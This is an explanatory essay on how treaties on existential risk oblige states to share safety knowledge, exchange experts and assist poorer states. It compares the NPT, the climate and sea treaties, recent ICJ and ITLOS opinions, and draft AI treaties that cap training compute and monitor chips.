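# Duties to share safety methods, exchange experts and assist poorer states in treaties on existential risk

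## Why risk treaties contain duties to share and assist, and how binding they are

Many treaties on dangerous technologies and shared hazards require states to help one another as well as to refrain from certain acts. States may have to exchange safety knowledge, lend each other experts, train foreign officials, supply equipment or pay part of a poorer state's costs. Agreements on nuclear energy, chemical weapons, the ozone layer, climate change and the sea all contain such duties, and institutes and researchers have included them in draft treaties on artificial intelligence (AI). These drafts are only proposals, so the evidence on how the duties work comes from the older agreements.

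An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, Grant Wilson treats it as the extreme end of global catastrophic risk, a wider class that includes any risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. The threshold for this wider class is imprecise. By one standard he reports, an event that kills 10 million people is a global catastrophe and one that kills 10,000 is not. The two world wars qualify as global catastrophes but not as existential disasters, because humanity recovered from both.

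A State Party is a state that has accepted a treaty in force as binding on itself. A treaty's duties bind only its States Parties, and they apply to companies and laboratories only through the laws of the state that hosts them. Customary international law applies to states generally, whatever treaties they have joined. It develops from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it.

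A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols. The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992 contains general duties on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added numerical limits for certain parties. The parties can also add detail at their regular meetings. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, held that decisions made at such meetings can create binding duties where the treaty provides for it (UN General Assembly, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). Decisions that record the parties' agreement on what the treaty means also count in interpreting it.

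### Help as a safety measure

When one state's failure would harm every state, the safety of all depends heavily on the state with the weakest precautions. In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett (2007) sorts global public goods, which benefit every state whether or not it paid for them, by whose effort decides the outcome. One state or a small group can supply some of these goods alone. Others depend on the combined effort of all states, and weakest-link goods depend on the states that contribute least. A review of the book contrasts climate change with polio. Monaco and Montenegro emit so little greenhouse gas that their absence from a climate effort would matter little, but the world cannot eradicate polio unless every country takes part.

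An invented example shows why this favours help to the least protected. Suppose that three states each run a hazardous technology, that their failures are independent, and that a failure in any one of them is a disaster for all. The first two states avoid disaster with probability 0.99 each and the third with probability 0.80. The chance that all three avoid it is the product:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.784

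If outside help raises the third state to 0.95, the joint figure becomes 0.931. If the help instead raises the first state from 0.99 to 0.999, the joint figure is only 0.791. Most of the gap arises because the third state has more room to improve. A one-point rise in the third state adds 0.98 of a point to the joint figure, which is not much more than the 0.79 added by a one-point rise in the first. But the first state has only one point left to gain, so perfect safety there would lift the joint figure to only 0.792, compared with 0.980 for perfect safety in the third state.

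The example leaves out cost, which could change the ranking. Help to the third state gains about twenty times as much as help to the first, so the two would be equally good value if help to the third cost about twenty times as much. The example also assumes that the states fail independently. In the pure weakest-link case, where the stronger states would fail only in circumstances where the weakest also fails, the joint chance is 0.80 and further precautions in the first state add nothing.

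The least protected states are also not necessarily the poorest. A poor state with no dangerous laboratory and no advanced AI developer has a figure close to 1 in this calculation, because it has nothing that could fail. Outside help may improve safety most in a rich state with a large industry and poor supervision. The safety argument therefore supports help wherever the hazard is, which is narrower than a general duty to assist developing countries.

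The history of smallpox suggests that donors may need a legal duty to give help even when it is very good value. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007), Barrett notes that some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease, so success depended on assistance from others, and that the global benefits of eradication exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1. Theory predicted that donors would provide the money, but in practice it was hard to raise, and Barrett concludes that success was not inevitable. According to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, one of the two obstacles he identified was free-riding among would-be donors, even though eradication was plainly in their own interest. A treaty duty is one way to stop donors from waiting for each other, but it works only if it is definite enough for one donor to tell whether another has met it.

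### Help as the price of joining

Assistance also gives states a reason to join. No state has to join a treaty, and some have good reasons not to. Joining may mean giving up a weapons option or a profitable industry, and a state that lacks a technology may see little gain in banning it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state would lose 10 units by joining and gain 4 in extra safety. It will stay out unless the other members provide at least 6 in assistance. If its membership is worth 20 to them, any amount between 6 and 20 leaves every state better off than if it stayed out.

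The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has this structure, pairing the duty to renounce nuclear weapons with help in civilian nuclear energy. So does the Montreal Protocol, which pairs controls on ozone-depleting chemicals with money for developing countries.

The safety argument for assistance and the bargain that offers help in return for joining do not always favour the same recipient or the same kind of help. Safety is best served by giving the least protected state whatever makes an accident or misuse less likely. The bargain requires giving the state whose absence would do the most damage whatever it wants, and its government may well want reactors more than reactor inspectors. When the technology is itself the source of the danger, a generous bargain can therefore add to the hazard that the treaty is meant to reduce, so drafters have to decide which purpose each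 clause serves.

### Conduct, result and the wording of a duty

The value of a promise to help depends on what counts as breaking it. An obligation of result, such as a duty to open a training centre by a fixed date, requires a state to bring about a stated outcome, and a shortfall is a breach however hard the state tried. An obligation of conduct, such as a duty to work towards better-trained inspectors in other countries, requires a proper effort, and a state can comply even if the outcome is never achieved.

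The Paris Agreement of 2015 contains both obligations of result and obligations of conduct. According to the UN General Assembly's text of the opinion, the ICJ classed the duty to prepare, communicate and maintain a national climate plan as an obligation of result, and the duty to carry out the plan as an obligation of conduct. The court found that neither type is automatically more onerous, that some duties have features of both, and that some treaty provisions do not fit the classification easily. In environmental law, an obligation of conduct requires due diligence, meaning that a state must use all the means at its disposal. Because states' means differ, the standard is more demanding for a rich state than for a poor one.

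Drafters signal the strength of a duty mainly through the verb. The table lists some wordings from treaties in force, roughly from strongest to weakest. UNCLOS is the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea.

| Wording | Provision | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| "shall provide financial resources" | Paris Agreement, Article 9(1), for developed countries | Money has to flow, but the article fixes no sum for any one state |
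| "shall … provide appropriate assistance" | UNCLOS, Article 202(b) and (c) | Some help is due, and the giver has latitude over what is appropriate |
| "shall cooperate … for the purpose of" | UNCLOS, Article 200 | A continuing effort in good faith to promote research and exchange data |
| "undertake to facilitate" | NPT, Article IV(2) | A binding promise to ease exchanges, with no duty to supply a particular item |
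| "shall endeavour to participate actively" | UNCLOS, Article 200 | A real attempt |
| "should enhance support" | Paris Agreement, Article 11(3), for developed countries | An expectation that a state can disappoint without a clear breach |
| "are encouraged to provide" | Paris Agreement, Article 9(2), for other states | Nothing; the words are an invitation |

How binding a duty is depends on how precisely the treaty defines it, as well as on the verb. "Shall provide appropriate assistance" uses the strongest verb available but leaves the amount, type and timing open. In its 2007 judgment on the Genocide Convention, the ICJ read "undertake" as a formal promise, so it is "facilitate" that makes "undertake to facilitate" weak. A clause under which each rich member undertakes to train twenty foreign inspectors a year would leave far less room for argument than most clauses with "shall".

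Some treaties also make one group's duties depend on another's. Under Article 4(7) of the UNFCCC, the extent to which developing countries carry out their commitments depends on whether developed countries deliver the promised finance and technology. The article adds that economic development and the eradication of poverty are the first priorities of developing countries. If the money does not arrive, poorer states can cite the article to justify doing less, which a bare promise of help would not let them do. This arrangement suits a treaty on a slow, cumulative harm, where a year's delay by a small emitter adds little to the total damage.

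A link like the one in Article 4(7) suits an existential risk much less well. If a state with a weak laboratory inspectorate relaxed its precautions because a donor had missed a payment, it would endanger the donor and everyone else. Donors would have a safety reason to help that state more, but the link would excuse it from protecting them. A drafter could reduce the conflict by making only duties on reporting, research or institution-building depend on aid and keeping the core safety rules unconditional.

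### What two courts said about cooperation and assistance

Two international courts have recently interpreted duties of this kind as they apply to climate change. The first was the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), which hears disputes and questions under UNCLOS. In December 2022 a commission of small island states asked it what UNCLOS requires states to do about greenhouse gas emissions, and the Tribunal answered on 21 May 2024.

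ITLOS's *Request for an Advisory Opinion* (2024) treats the duty to cooperate on international rules as an obligation of conduct. States must take part meaningfully, in good faith and with due diligence, but they do not have to reach agreement. Compliance depends on their effort, although the results may be relevant evidence. The duty continues after a state joins the UNFCCC or the Paris Agreement, because the rules have to be updated as scientific knowledge advances. A similar reading would matter a good deal for a treaty on AI or engineered pathogens, since the safety methods in use at signature would soon be out of date.

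Under Articles 200 and 201, states must cooperate to promote research, encourage the exchange of data about pollution, including its "risks and remedies", and establish scientific criteria for regulation. The Tribunal reasoned that common rules are ineffective without a sound scientific basis, which states build by pooling what they know.

Article 202 requires states to assist developing states, and the forms of assistance it lists are unusually concrete. They include training scientific and technical staff, helping them take part in international programmes, supplying equipment, building the capacity to manufacture it, and advising on research and monitoring facilities. According to ITLOS, the list is not exhaustive, and "other assistance" may include funding, since training and equipment cost money. Article 203 gives developing states preference when international organisations allocate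 funds and technical help. The judges inferred from it that states must use their membership of those organisations to put this preference into practice.

The Tribunal gave two grounds for assistance. The first, which is close to the safety argument, is that less capable states need help from better-placed states to meet their responsibilities. The second is that vulnerable states contribute less to emissions and suffer more from them, so assistance addresses an inequity. This fairness argument is separate from the safety and bargaining arguments, and it would apply to AI to the extent that a few states develop the technology and all states bear the risk.

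ITLOS's *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31* (2024), the press release that reproduces the formal answers, lists assistance to developing states as a "specific obligation". However, Fitzmaurice and Ivanova (2026), in a commentary for the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, describe the assistance measures as subject to states' discretion, and the opinion itself describes their content as broadly outlined. A rich state could probably defend giving a little, in a form that suited it, but would find it hard to defend giving nothing.

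The ICJ answered a broader question from the UN General Assembly on 23 July 2025. It found that customary law contains a duty to cooperate to protect the environment, which therefore binds all states, including those outside the climate treaties. A state outside them can meet the customary duty by cooperating in an equivalent way, but it has the burden of showing that its policies conform. In the General Assembly's text of the opinion, the principal forms of cooperation under the Paris Agreement are financial assistance, technology transfer and capacity building, which means helping a state become able to do the work itself. States may choose their means, as long as the choice is consistent with good faith and due diligence. The two courts agree that states have a legal duty to help, that they are judged by their effort, and that the state giving help largely chooses the means.

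Neither opinion binds any state. An advisory opinion answers a legal question from a body entitled to ask it. Governments and later courts tend to take the answer seriously, but nobody can enforce it as a judgment. *"Stringent Due Diligence", Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States* (2024) notes that the earlier opinion, from ITLOS, covered what states must do but not the legal consequences of a breach. The ICJ addressed those consequences, but only in general terms and not for any particular state.

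ITLOS also held that the duty to assist covers only protecting the marine environment and controlling its pollution, and the customary duty that the ICJ described concerns the environment. Drafters of an AI treaty can learn from these opinions how judges are likely to read a cooperation clause, but the duties themselves would not apply to AI, except perhaps where an accident would also do serious environmental damage.

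### Whether human rights law already obliges states to act

The Council of Europe adopted a binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on AI, in May 2024. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden observe in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that it contains nothing specific on extinction. They argue that states nevertheless already have a duty to act under the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and in regional human rights treaties.

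The right to life forbids a state to kill arbitrarily and requires it to protect people from threats that others create. The European Court of Human Rights has also applied this duty to a natural disaster. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in 2017 that a state can be responsible for significant damage that activities on its territory cause abroad. Human rights law places no direct duties on private AI developers, but the state that hosts them must regulate them. In earlier cases on dangerous activities, states had to regulate licensing, operation, security and supervision.

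The difficulty for this argument is that the risk is uncertain. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection for threatened individuals, the European Court asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to life. Extinction through AI does not obviously meet that test, and Druzin and colleagues accept that there is no scientific consensus on how likely it is. They reply that the law now extends to less certain threats. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, now refers to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and has endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental degradation and climate change. The European Court has held that the duty arises from a dangerous activity itself, such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes, so a state must regulate the activity before anything goes wrong. Both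 rulings, however, came after accidents (an explosion at the waste site and a flood from the reservoir). Druzin and colleagues infer from such authorities that the right to life calls for precaution against any grave, large-scale threat, even where the evidence is incomplete.

The main objection is that the cases are too narrow to support this inference. They concern floods, pollution, public health and rising seas, hazards whose mechanisms people broadly understand, and the Committee endorsed precaution specifically for the environment. The article cites *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) because the Committee considered threats to life ten to fifteen years away, but the Committee found no breach of the right to life in that case. The ICJ's opinion came a few months after the article and offers only partial support. According to the General Assembly's text, precaution is a principle that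 guides the reading of the climate treaties and is not a standalone obligation within them. That weakens the claim that precaution can create a duty by itself, but leaves open the more modest claim that it should inform how courts read the right to life.

Critics also object on policy grounds. Druzin and colleagues cite the legal scholar John McGinnis, who holds that the benefits of AI are certain while its existential risk is disputed, so regulation of that risk should wait. They respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, who makes an exception for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. This is a fair reply on policy, but it does not show that a court would find a legal duty.

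Even if the argument succeeded completely, it would do little to support a duty to assist other states. It would oblige a state to license and supervise its own developers, and the article leaves the form of that regulation to later work. The precautionary principle does offer some support for sharing information. In the *MOX Plant* case of 2001, which the article also cites, ITLOS held that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a nuclear fuel plant and to devise ways of dealing with them together. That order covered information and joint planning between two neighbours about one plant. A duty to train another state's inspectors or to pay for their equipment would still need a treaty.

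## What the draft treaties require of states

The draft treaties on existential risk, most of them about AI, focus on what states must stop, declare and let others inspect. They contain few clauses on sharing safety methods or helping other states, and those clauses are weakly worded. This may be partly because treaty drafting has received little attention. Villalobos and Maas (2024) observed in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that very few proposals for governing AI had discussed treaty models or design.

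### Proposals for existential risks in general

In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, Wilson and Baum (2013) compared several UN bodies and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states, as places where states could negotiate a treaty on technologies such as bioengineering and AI. They suggested that the best option might be a new international body that would study the technologies first and draft a treaty later.

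Their article proposes no duties for states, but it identifies an obstacle to any new duties, which they call treaty fatigue. Some developing countries lack the resources to administer more treaties, and some developed countries do not want to spend more on treaty obligations. A poor state may therefore need help just to file the reports a treaty requires, while the states able to pay for that help are reluctant to do so.

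*The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks* (Kohler, 2020) proposes a general agreement under which a panel of experts or of members' representatives would identify urgent existential risks by a qualified majority. A risk counts as urgent if the cost of reducing it is rising rapidly or if it is about to become unmanageable. Every member would have to counter these risks on its own territory, and a member that could not do so alone would have to seek help from the others. If a member refused to act, the others could take all necessary lawful steps to compel it.

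The duty to seek help is unusual because it falls on the state that needs it. Manfred Kohler, founder of the Regulatory Institute, justified it in The Regulatory Review on the grounds that some states refuse foreign assistance out of pride or concern for their sovereignty, even when they cannot deal with a danger themselves. If one state failed to act against a deadly pathogen, it could greatly raise the cost to all the others or make the risk impossible to control. But his list contains no matching duty to give help. A state with no laboratory staff would have to ask the other members for some, and all of them could decline without breaking the agreement.

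Kohler accepts that the duty to seek help and the power to compel others conflict with the established order of international agreements. He notes that a new agreement can override an older one only if every party to the older one consents. He therefore proposes a sanction clause that states would add to treaties on other subjects whenever they amended those treaties. The clause would let a state suspend its obligations towards another state that "fails to act" against an urgent existential risk.

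This wording could hurt poor states. The power to compel covers only states that refuse to act, but a state may also fail to act because it lacks money or trained people. Unless drafters added an exception for inability, such a state could lose trade benefits or aid under other treaties without having received any help with the risk. By contrast, Article 4(7) of the UN climate convention lets developing countries do less when the promised support does not arrive.

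The Regulatory Institute has also drafted a Convention on Existential Risks. Its announcement does not describe any clause on sharing knowledge or assisting other states, but it does give reasons for having a general convention. One reason is that new risks can emerge at any time, and negotiating a separate treaty for each would take years. Another is that states might accept more intrusion on their sovereignty for an existential risk than for an ordinary one.

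The institute also worries about places that no state effectively controls. A gene-editing laboratory needs little space and could operate on a ship sailing the high seas under a weak state's flag, so the institute concludes that the oceans need surveillance. The same example would also support helping the flag state inspect its own ships, which might be cheaper and would intrude less on its sovereignty.

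### AI drafts from 2023 to early 2025

Most draft AI treaties regulate models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. More computation tends to produce a more capable model. It also requires specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count more easily than they can judge a model's capabilities.

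*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a complete draft treaty, which later researchers credit jointly to Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. It would require States Parties to prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP.

The treaty's sharing duties mostly concern warnings. Article VIII sets up a hotline between national leaders for threats to global security from AI. It also requires each State Party to report evidence of dangerous AI development, insights about dangerous capabilities and suspected violations. If a government laboratory devised a new test and used it to discover that a model could help design a weapon, the state would have to report the capability. It is less clear whether the state would also have to hand over the test. Article IV requires states to share information "in good faith" about monitoring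 AI capabilities, which could include the test, but a state that wanted to keep it could argue that a summary of the results was enough.

Article VII is the closest thing to an assistance clause. Each State Party undertakes to collaborate in good faith to establish effective measures so that the potential benefits of safe AI "are distributed globally". This is an obligation of conduct, so states that negotiated in good faith but agreed on nothing would still comply. The clause is weaker than its counterpart in the NPT, whose members undertake to facilitate exchanges of equipment and information without first having to agree on a scheme.

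Miotti's draft contains no clause on exchanging experts, training officials or paying a poorer state's costs, although its other duties would be expensive. Each State Party must write and regularly test a plan for halting dangerous AI development, declare large concentrations of chips and attend a conference in Geneva at least once a year. It must also make developers above the lower threshold follow safeguards, examples of which include security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. The treaty would commit states to negotiate the creation of an international agency to research how to control powerful AI, but it does not require that agency to train anyone.

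Other proposals would pool safety research in a joint laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023, including Tolga Bilge's 2023 Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. Bilge's treaty would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to develop models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all development above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The laboratory would also research safety.

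*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs and Clare, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, makes a similar proposal, with limits set by level of risk. According to Scholefield and colleagues, an international laboratory would develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk. No one could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control measures existed.

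The findings of a joint laboratory belong to a common institution from the start, which avoids the difficulty of persuading governments to share their own. Whether a poor state benefits depends on whether it can send staff to the laboratory and use the results at home. A framework convention would normally leave rules on such matters to a later protocol, so a poor state might join without knowing what help it would receive.

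Scholefield and colleagues also propose their own Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would require rigorous oversight of AI development above a computation threshold. Auditors would examine the models, the developer's information security and how the developer is run. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. These institutes are mostly government bodies that test advanced models.

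The network would probably begin with few poor member states. The review lists institutes or similar bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, all high-income. It also excludes global inequality, on the ground that the proposals it discusses do not directly apply to that problem. That is fairly good evidence that the early AI drafts were not designed with poorer states' needs in mind.

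The review also suggests that a duty to share safety methods would cover little at present. Researchers do not yet know how to build valid, reliable and comprehensive tests of AI models, and slightly rewording a test question can change the results considerably. The UK institute has stated that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A state that received such tests but had no staff who understood their limits could easily trust a pass too much.

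### Two drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published two draft treaties in late 2025. MIRI expects that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks, would cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like present methods. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from September, accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from November, is a substantially revised version.

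The two drafts have nearly the same core restrictions. States Parties would ban AI training that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP and would place every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared and monitored facility. But the drafts differ considerably in who governs, who pays and who receives information.

The September draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency. Every State Party has one vote in the agency's conference, which determines overall policy and adopts the budget. A 15-member council has five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for members elected with a fair geographical spread. *Article III* requires all States Parties to fund the regular budget through assessed contributions, which are set by a scale that follows the UN's, with a floor and a ceiling.

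Under Article III, safety research and capacity building depend on voluntary contributions. Members have the "option" of funding research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and interpretability (understanding how the systems work internally). They could also fund capacity building, including beneficial uses of safe AI, testing facilities, good practices and information sharing, with some joint activities loosely modelled on nuclear security support centres. The agency could therefore require every member to pay for inspections, but no government would be in breach if none donated anything for training. A majority of poorer states in the conference could try to move training into the regular budget, but the states with the largest assessments would reply that Article III reserves it for voluntary funding.

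Scher and colleagues replaced these arrangements with a coalition led by an Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. The council adopts the budget, and only its members pay assessed contributions. Their draft drops the conference in which every state had a vote, along with the clause on voluntary contributions for safety research and capacity building. The council can amend the agreement by consensus. Other States Parties can recommend amendments, which the council must consider but need not adopt. A poor state outside the council would therefore not have to contribute to the regular budget, but it would no longer have a vote on how the coalition spends the money.

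Article VI of both drafts sets a presumption of approval for sales of AI chips between States Parties and a presumption of denial for sales to outsiders. This is the main material benefit of joining. The presumption of approval does not cover chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues explain that chips are typically useful for only a few years, while a factory could supply them for many, and that a state might join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. In their version, every council member must consent to each transfer of such equipment. The presumption of approval removes a legal obstacle to buying chips, but it does little for a state that cannot afford them.

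Article VIII forbids states to assist, encourage or share banned research, including by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. A university that took in a visiting scholar to work on a banned subject would put its government in breach. In the September draft, the restricted field from which the agency chooses what to ban is very wide. It includes improvements that make developing, deploying or using AI more efficient, and training methods suited to ordinary consumer hardware. A state with few chips would probably gain most from these improvements.

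The November version is more permissive. It restricts only research that would materially advance ASI development or undermine verification, and it encourages applied work in fields such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. The restriction would still cover some methods of training AI on cheap hardware.

In both drafts, officials of the central body may test models trained within the limits and give member governments a summary of the results. A government can access a model it did not train only if the owner agrees. The body's head may release more detail if doing so may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The central body therefore decides whether to share test results, and states have no right to them.

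Scher and colleagues also included the most demanding sharing duty in these drafts. Article X requires the coalition's technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. No other state has this right, so the duty benefits the two governments that already know most about advanced AI. It is meant to let each of them check the other's compliance, since neither would rely on the technical body alone.

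The September draft states most duties with "shall", while the November version mostly uses the plain present tense, as in "Each Party does not develop" ASI. A government could argue that the present tense only describes an expectation. But Article I refers to the agreement's "obligations", which suggests that the drafters meant the duties to be binding.

### The clauses compared

The table compares Kohler's proposed agreement with the three AI drafts by Miotti and MIRI.

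| Draft | Sharing safety knowledge | Expert exchange | Help for poorer states | Funding | Strength of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohler | None listed | None listed | A duty to seek help, with no duty to give it | None listed | An "obligation" on the state in need |
| Miotti | Monitoring information, danger reports and a hotline | None | Good-faith work on spreading the benefits of safe AI | None | "Undertakes to collaborate", a duty of effort |
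| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Good practices, if donors pay; test results at the agency's discretion | Inspectors and auditors, plus one representative per state in the research division | Capacity building, if donors pay; presumed approval of chip sales | Assessed on all members for the regular budget; voluntary for safety research and capacity building | "Shall" for most controls; an "option" to fund help |
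| Scher and colleagues | Everything to the United States and China; discretionary for other states | US and Chinese inspectors and auditors, plus one representative per state in the research division | Presumed approval of chip sales; no capacity-building clause | Assessed on council members only | Present tense for controls; no duty to help |

Under these drafts, experts cross borders mainly to inspect, audit or interview, rather than to learn from each other, as the column on expert exchange shows. The exception is that each state sends a representative to the division that decides which research to restrict. An official from a poor state could learn a good deal in that post, but that is not its purpose, and neither draft mentions funding for it.

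Scher and colleagues model their preamble on that of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all parties. Their preamble seeks "to preserve access to the benefits" of AI. But the NPT supports its preamble with a binding article on facilitating exchanges, and the closest equivalent in the MIRI drafts is the presumption in favour of chip sales.

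### What one poor state could demand

Suppose a poor State Party has no AI company and no AI safety staff, but its national university keeps three servers in one building, each with eight H100 chips. Scher and colleagues list this arrangement of 24 chips as an example of a cluster that a state must declare.

Kohler's agreement would require a government to ask for help if it faced an urgent existential risk it could not handle alone, but would not entitle it to a response. Under the joint-laboratory proposals, a government's position would depend on its access to staff posts and findings at the laboratory.

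Under Miotti's draft treaty, a member government could demand a connection to the hotline, which every State Party undertakes to establish and join. It could also expect other members to report dangers and to take part honestly in talks on distributing AI's benefits. The treaty would not entitle it to an adviser, a training course or money.

Its own duties would begin at a low level of activity. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations. At that speed, the university's 24 chips would pass Miotti's lower threshold of 10²¹ in about 12 hours:

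7.3 days × (16 ÷ 24) × (10²¹ ÷ 10²²) = 0.49 days

The figure is approximate because the two drafts count operations differently, but a government with no specialists would probably have to regulate any model its university trained for more than about half a day.

Under the September MIRI draft, the government would have 120 days to locate and register the cluster and would have to update the register at least every 90 days. It would also need a domestic agency that could keep in touch with researchers, impose penalties and contain accidental discoveries. A training run of more than about five days on the cluster would exceed 10²² FLOP, so it would have to be reported to the international agency in advance. The university could go ahead if 30 days passed without a reply or a request for more time from that agency.

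In return, the state would have several rights that cost it little to use. It could vote on the budget and stand for an elected seat on the council. It could ask whether a planned project was lawful, and the research division would be responsible for answering. It could raise a concern about any other member's conduct, and that member would have to acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. It could ask for training, but would receive it only if another government chose to pay.

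Under the November draft, the state would have most of the same administrative duties but would pay no assessed contribution. It would keep its rights to ask about research and obtain clarification from other members, but would have no vote on the budget. The five-day training run would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors physically present at the university, and either could refuse. No rule treats silence as approval, so the project might wait a long time for two busy inspectorates to send people to a small cluster.

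An appendix to the November paper mentions that a country may "optionally enlist external assistance" to find its chips, but no state has a duty to provide it. The government in this example would be entitled to an explanation from Washington or Beijing within five days, but would have nobody qualified to judge whether it was true.

### Why the drafters put restriction first

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for concentrating on restriction. The most basic is that, in their view, nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, including regulators and any international standards body. If they are right, no state has a safety method it could share that would make developing ASI safe. Sharing existing methods might even do harm if it made governments confident enough to continue development.

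They also argue that a halt works only if it covers every country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The strongest reason for limiting the exchange of knowledge comes from the arithmetic of efficiency. According to an estimate they cite, better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. After three years of such progress, a model that had needed 10²⁴ operations would need:

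10²⁴ ÷ 3³ = 3.7 × 10²²

On 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could escape monitoring, the original model would take about two years to train. After three years of research progress, it would take about 27 days. If research continued and spread freely, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The same researchers estimated that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, by itself cut the required computation about sevenfold.

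This argument is persuasive for methods that make AI cheaper to train, but it does not apply to most of what a new inspectorate would need to know, such as how to trace chip sales, read a data centre's power records or protect a whistleblower. Teaching officials those skills would not make superintelligence easier to build.

The drafters do not think they need to offer aid to persuade poorer states to join. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could use their influence to attract nearly all other states. They mention security and access to AI infrastructure as possible inducements, and economic sanctions if stronger measures prove necessary. This departs from the bargain in the nuclear and ozone treaties. The approach may be realistic about power, but it depends on close cooperation between two rivals, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither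 was concerned enough about ASI in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

### The objection that poorer states get little

One objection to the drafts is that poorer states would accept new duties and give up some useful research for very little in return. In their own summary of the agreement's downsides, Scher and colleagues list lost AI benefits, risks of authoritarian abuse, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information, and costs to industry and financial markets, but they omit the administrative burden on states with small governments.

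The drafters could reply that protection from extinction is a very large benefit, and that poor states would give up little to receive it. People everywhere could also keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above the agreement's limit as of mid-2025. Developers have openly released many of these, and the agreement would restrict only large-scale further training of them.

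The strength of this reply depends mainly on how likely a government thinks the catastrophe is. A government that shares MIRI's view would expect to gain more from a working halt than from any plausible aid programme, while one that doubts it would see mostly paperwork and lost research. The drafters hope that some states would support a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or the misuse of AI, but those risks are less certain to outweigh the losses for a country that hopes to use cheap AI to develop.

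There is also an objection based on safety, separate from fairness. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect that those below 100 may become quite difficult to find. For smaller sites, they rely on domestic authorities that can demand sales records, interview technicians and use the police. A country without a competent authority would therefore be a good place to hide a cluster. Under the weakest-link argument, such a country might pose no danger when it joined but become dangerous later because other countries had tightened their controls. Foreign inspectors could fill part of the gap, but they would still need local officials with legal powers and some knowledge of what to look for.

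The November paper partly addresses the need for support in its path towards the agreement, which Scher and colleagues present as hypothetical and do not recommend. The early stages include money for international safety research and "pooled resource mechanisms" that would let countries benefit from AI without running fully independent programmes. A later preparatory stage adds investment in shared research infrastructure. Support would therefore begin before the binding limits, but the agreement has no clause to continue it.

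Drafters could close the most dangerous part of this gap by requiring the regular budget to cover training and equipment for national chip-registration offices, as it already covers inspections. This would not weaken any restriction, and it would give poor states a claim to the help that the other members most need them to receive.

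## How states share safety methods

The draft AI treaties would mostly let a central body decide which governments receive test results. Under existing arrangements, which are looser, a safety method usually reaches another country in one of four ways: experts publish it as an international standard, a government describes it in a report that other governments examine, several governments try it out together, or a government notifies others of an accident they can learn from.

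| Channel | What goes in | Who sees it | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard | Expert drafts and governments' comments | Anyone | An agreed text of requirements and advice | States may ignore it, and revision takes years |
| National report with peer review | A government's account of its own practice | The other parties, and often the public | Questions, answers and suggestions | Some governments report late, vaguely or not at all |
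| Joint testing | A common test and something to run it on | The participants, then readers of a summary | Evidence on whether the test gives the same answer in different hands | Participants leave out whatever they cannot disclose |
| Incident notice | The time, place, cause and likely course of an accident | The governments notified | A warning, and later perhaps a lesson | The state that had the accident decides whether to report it |

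### Published standards

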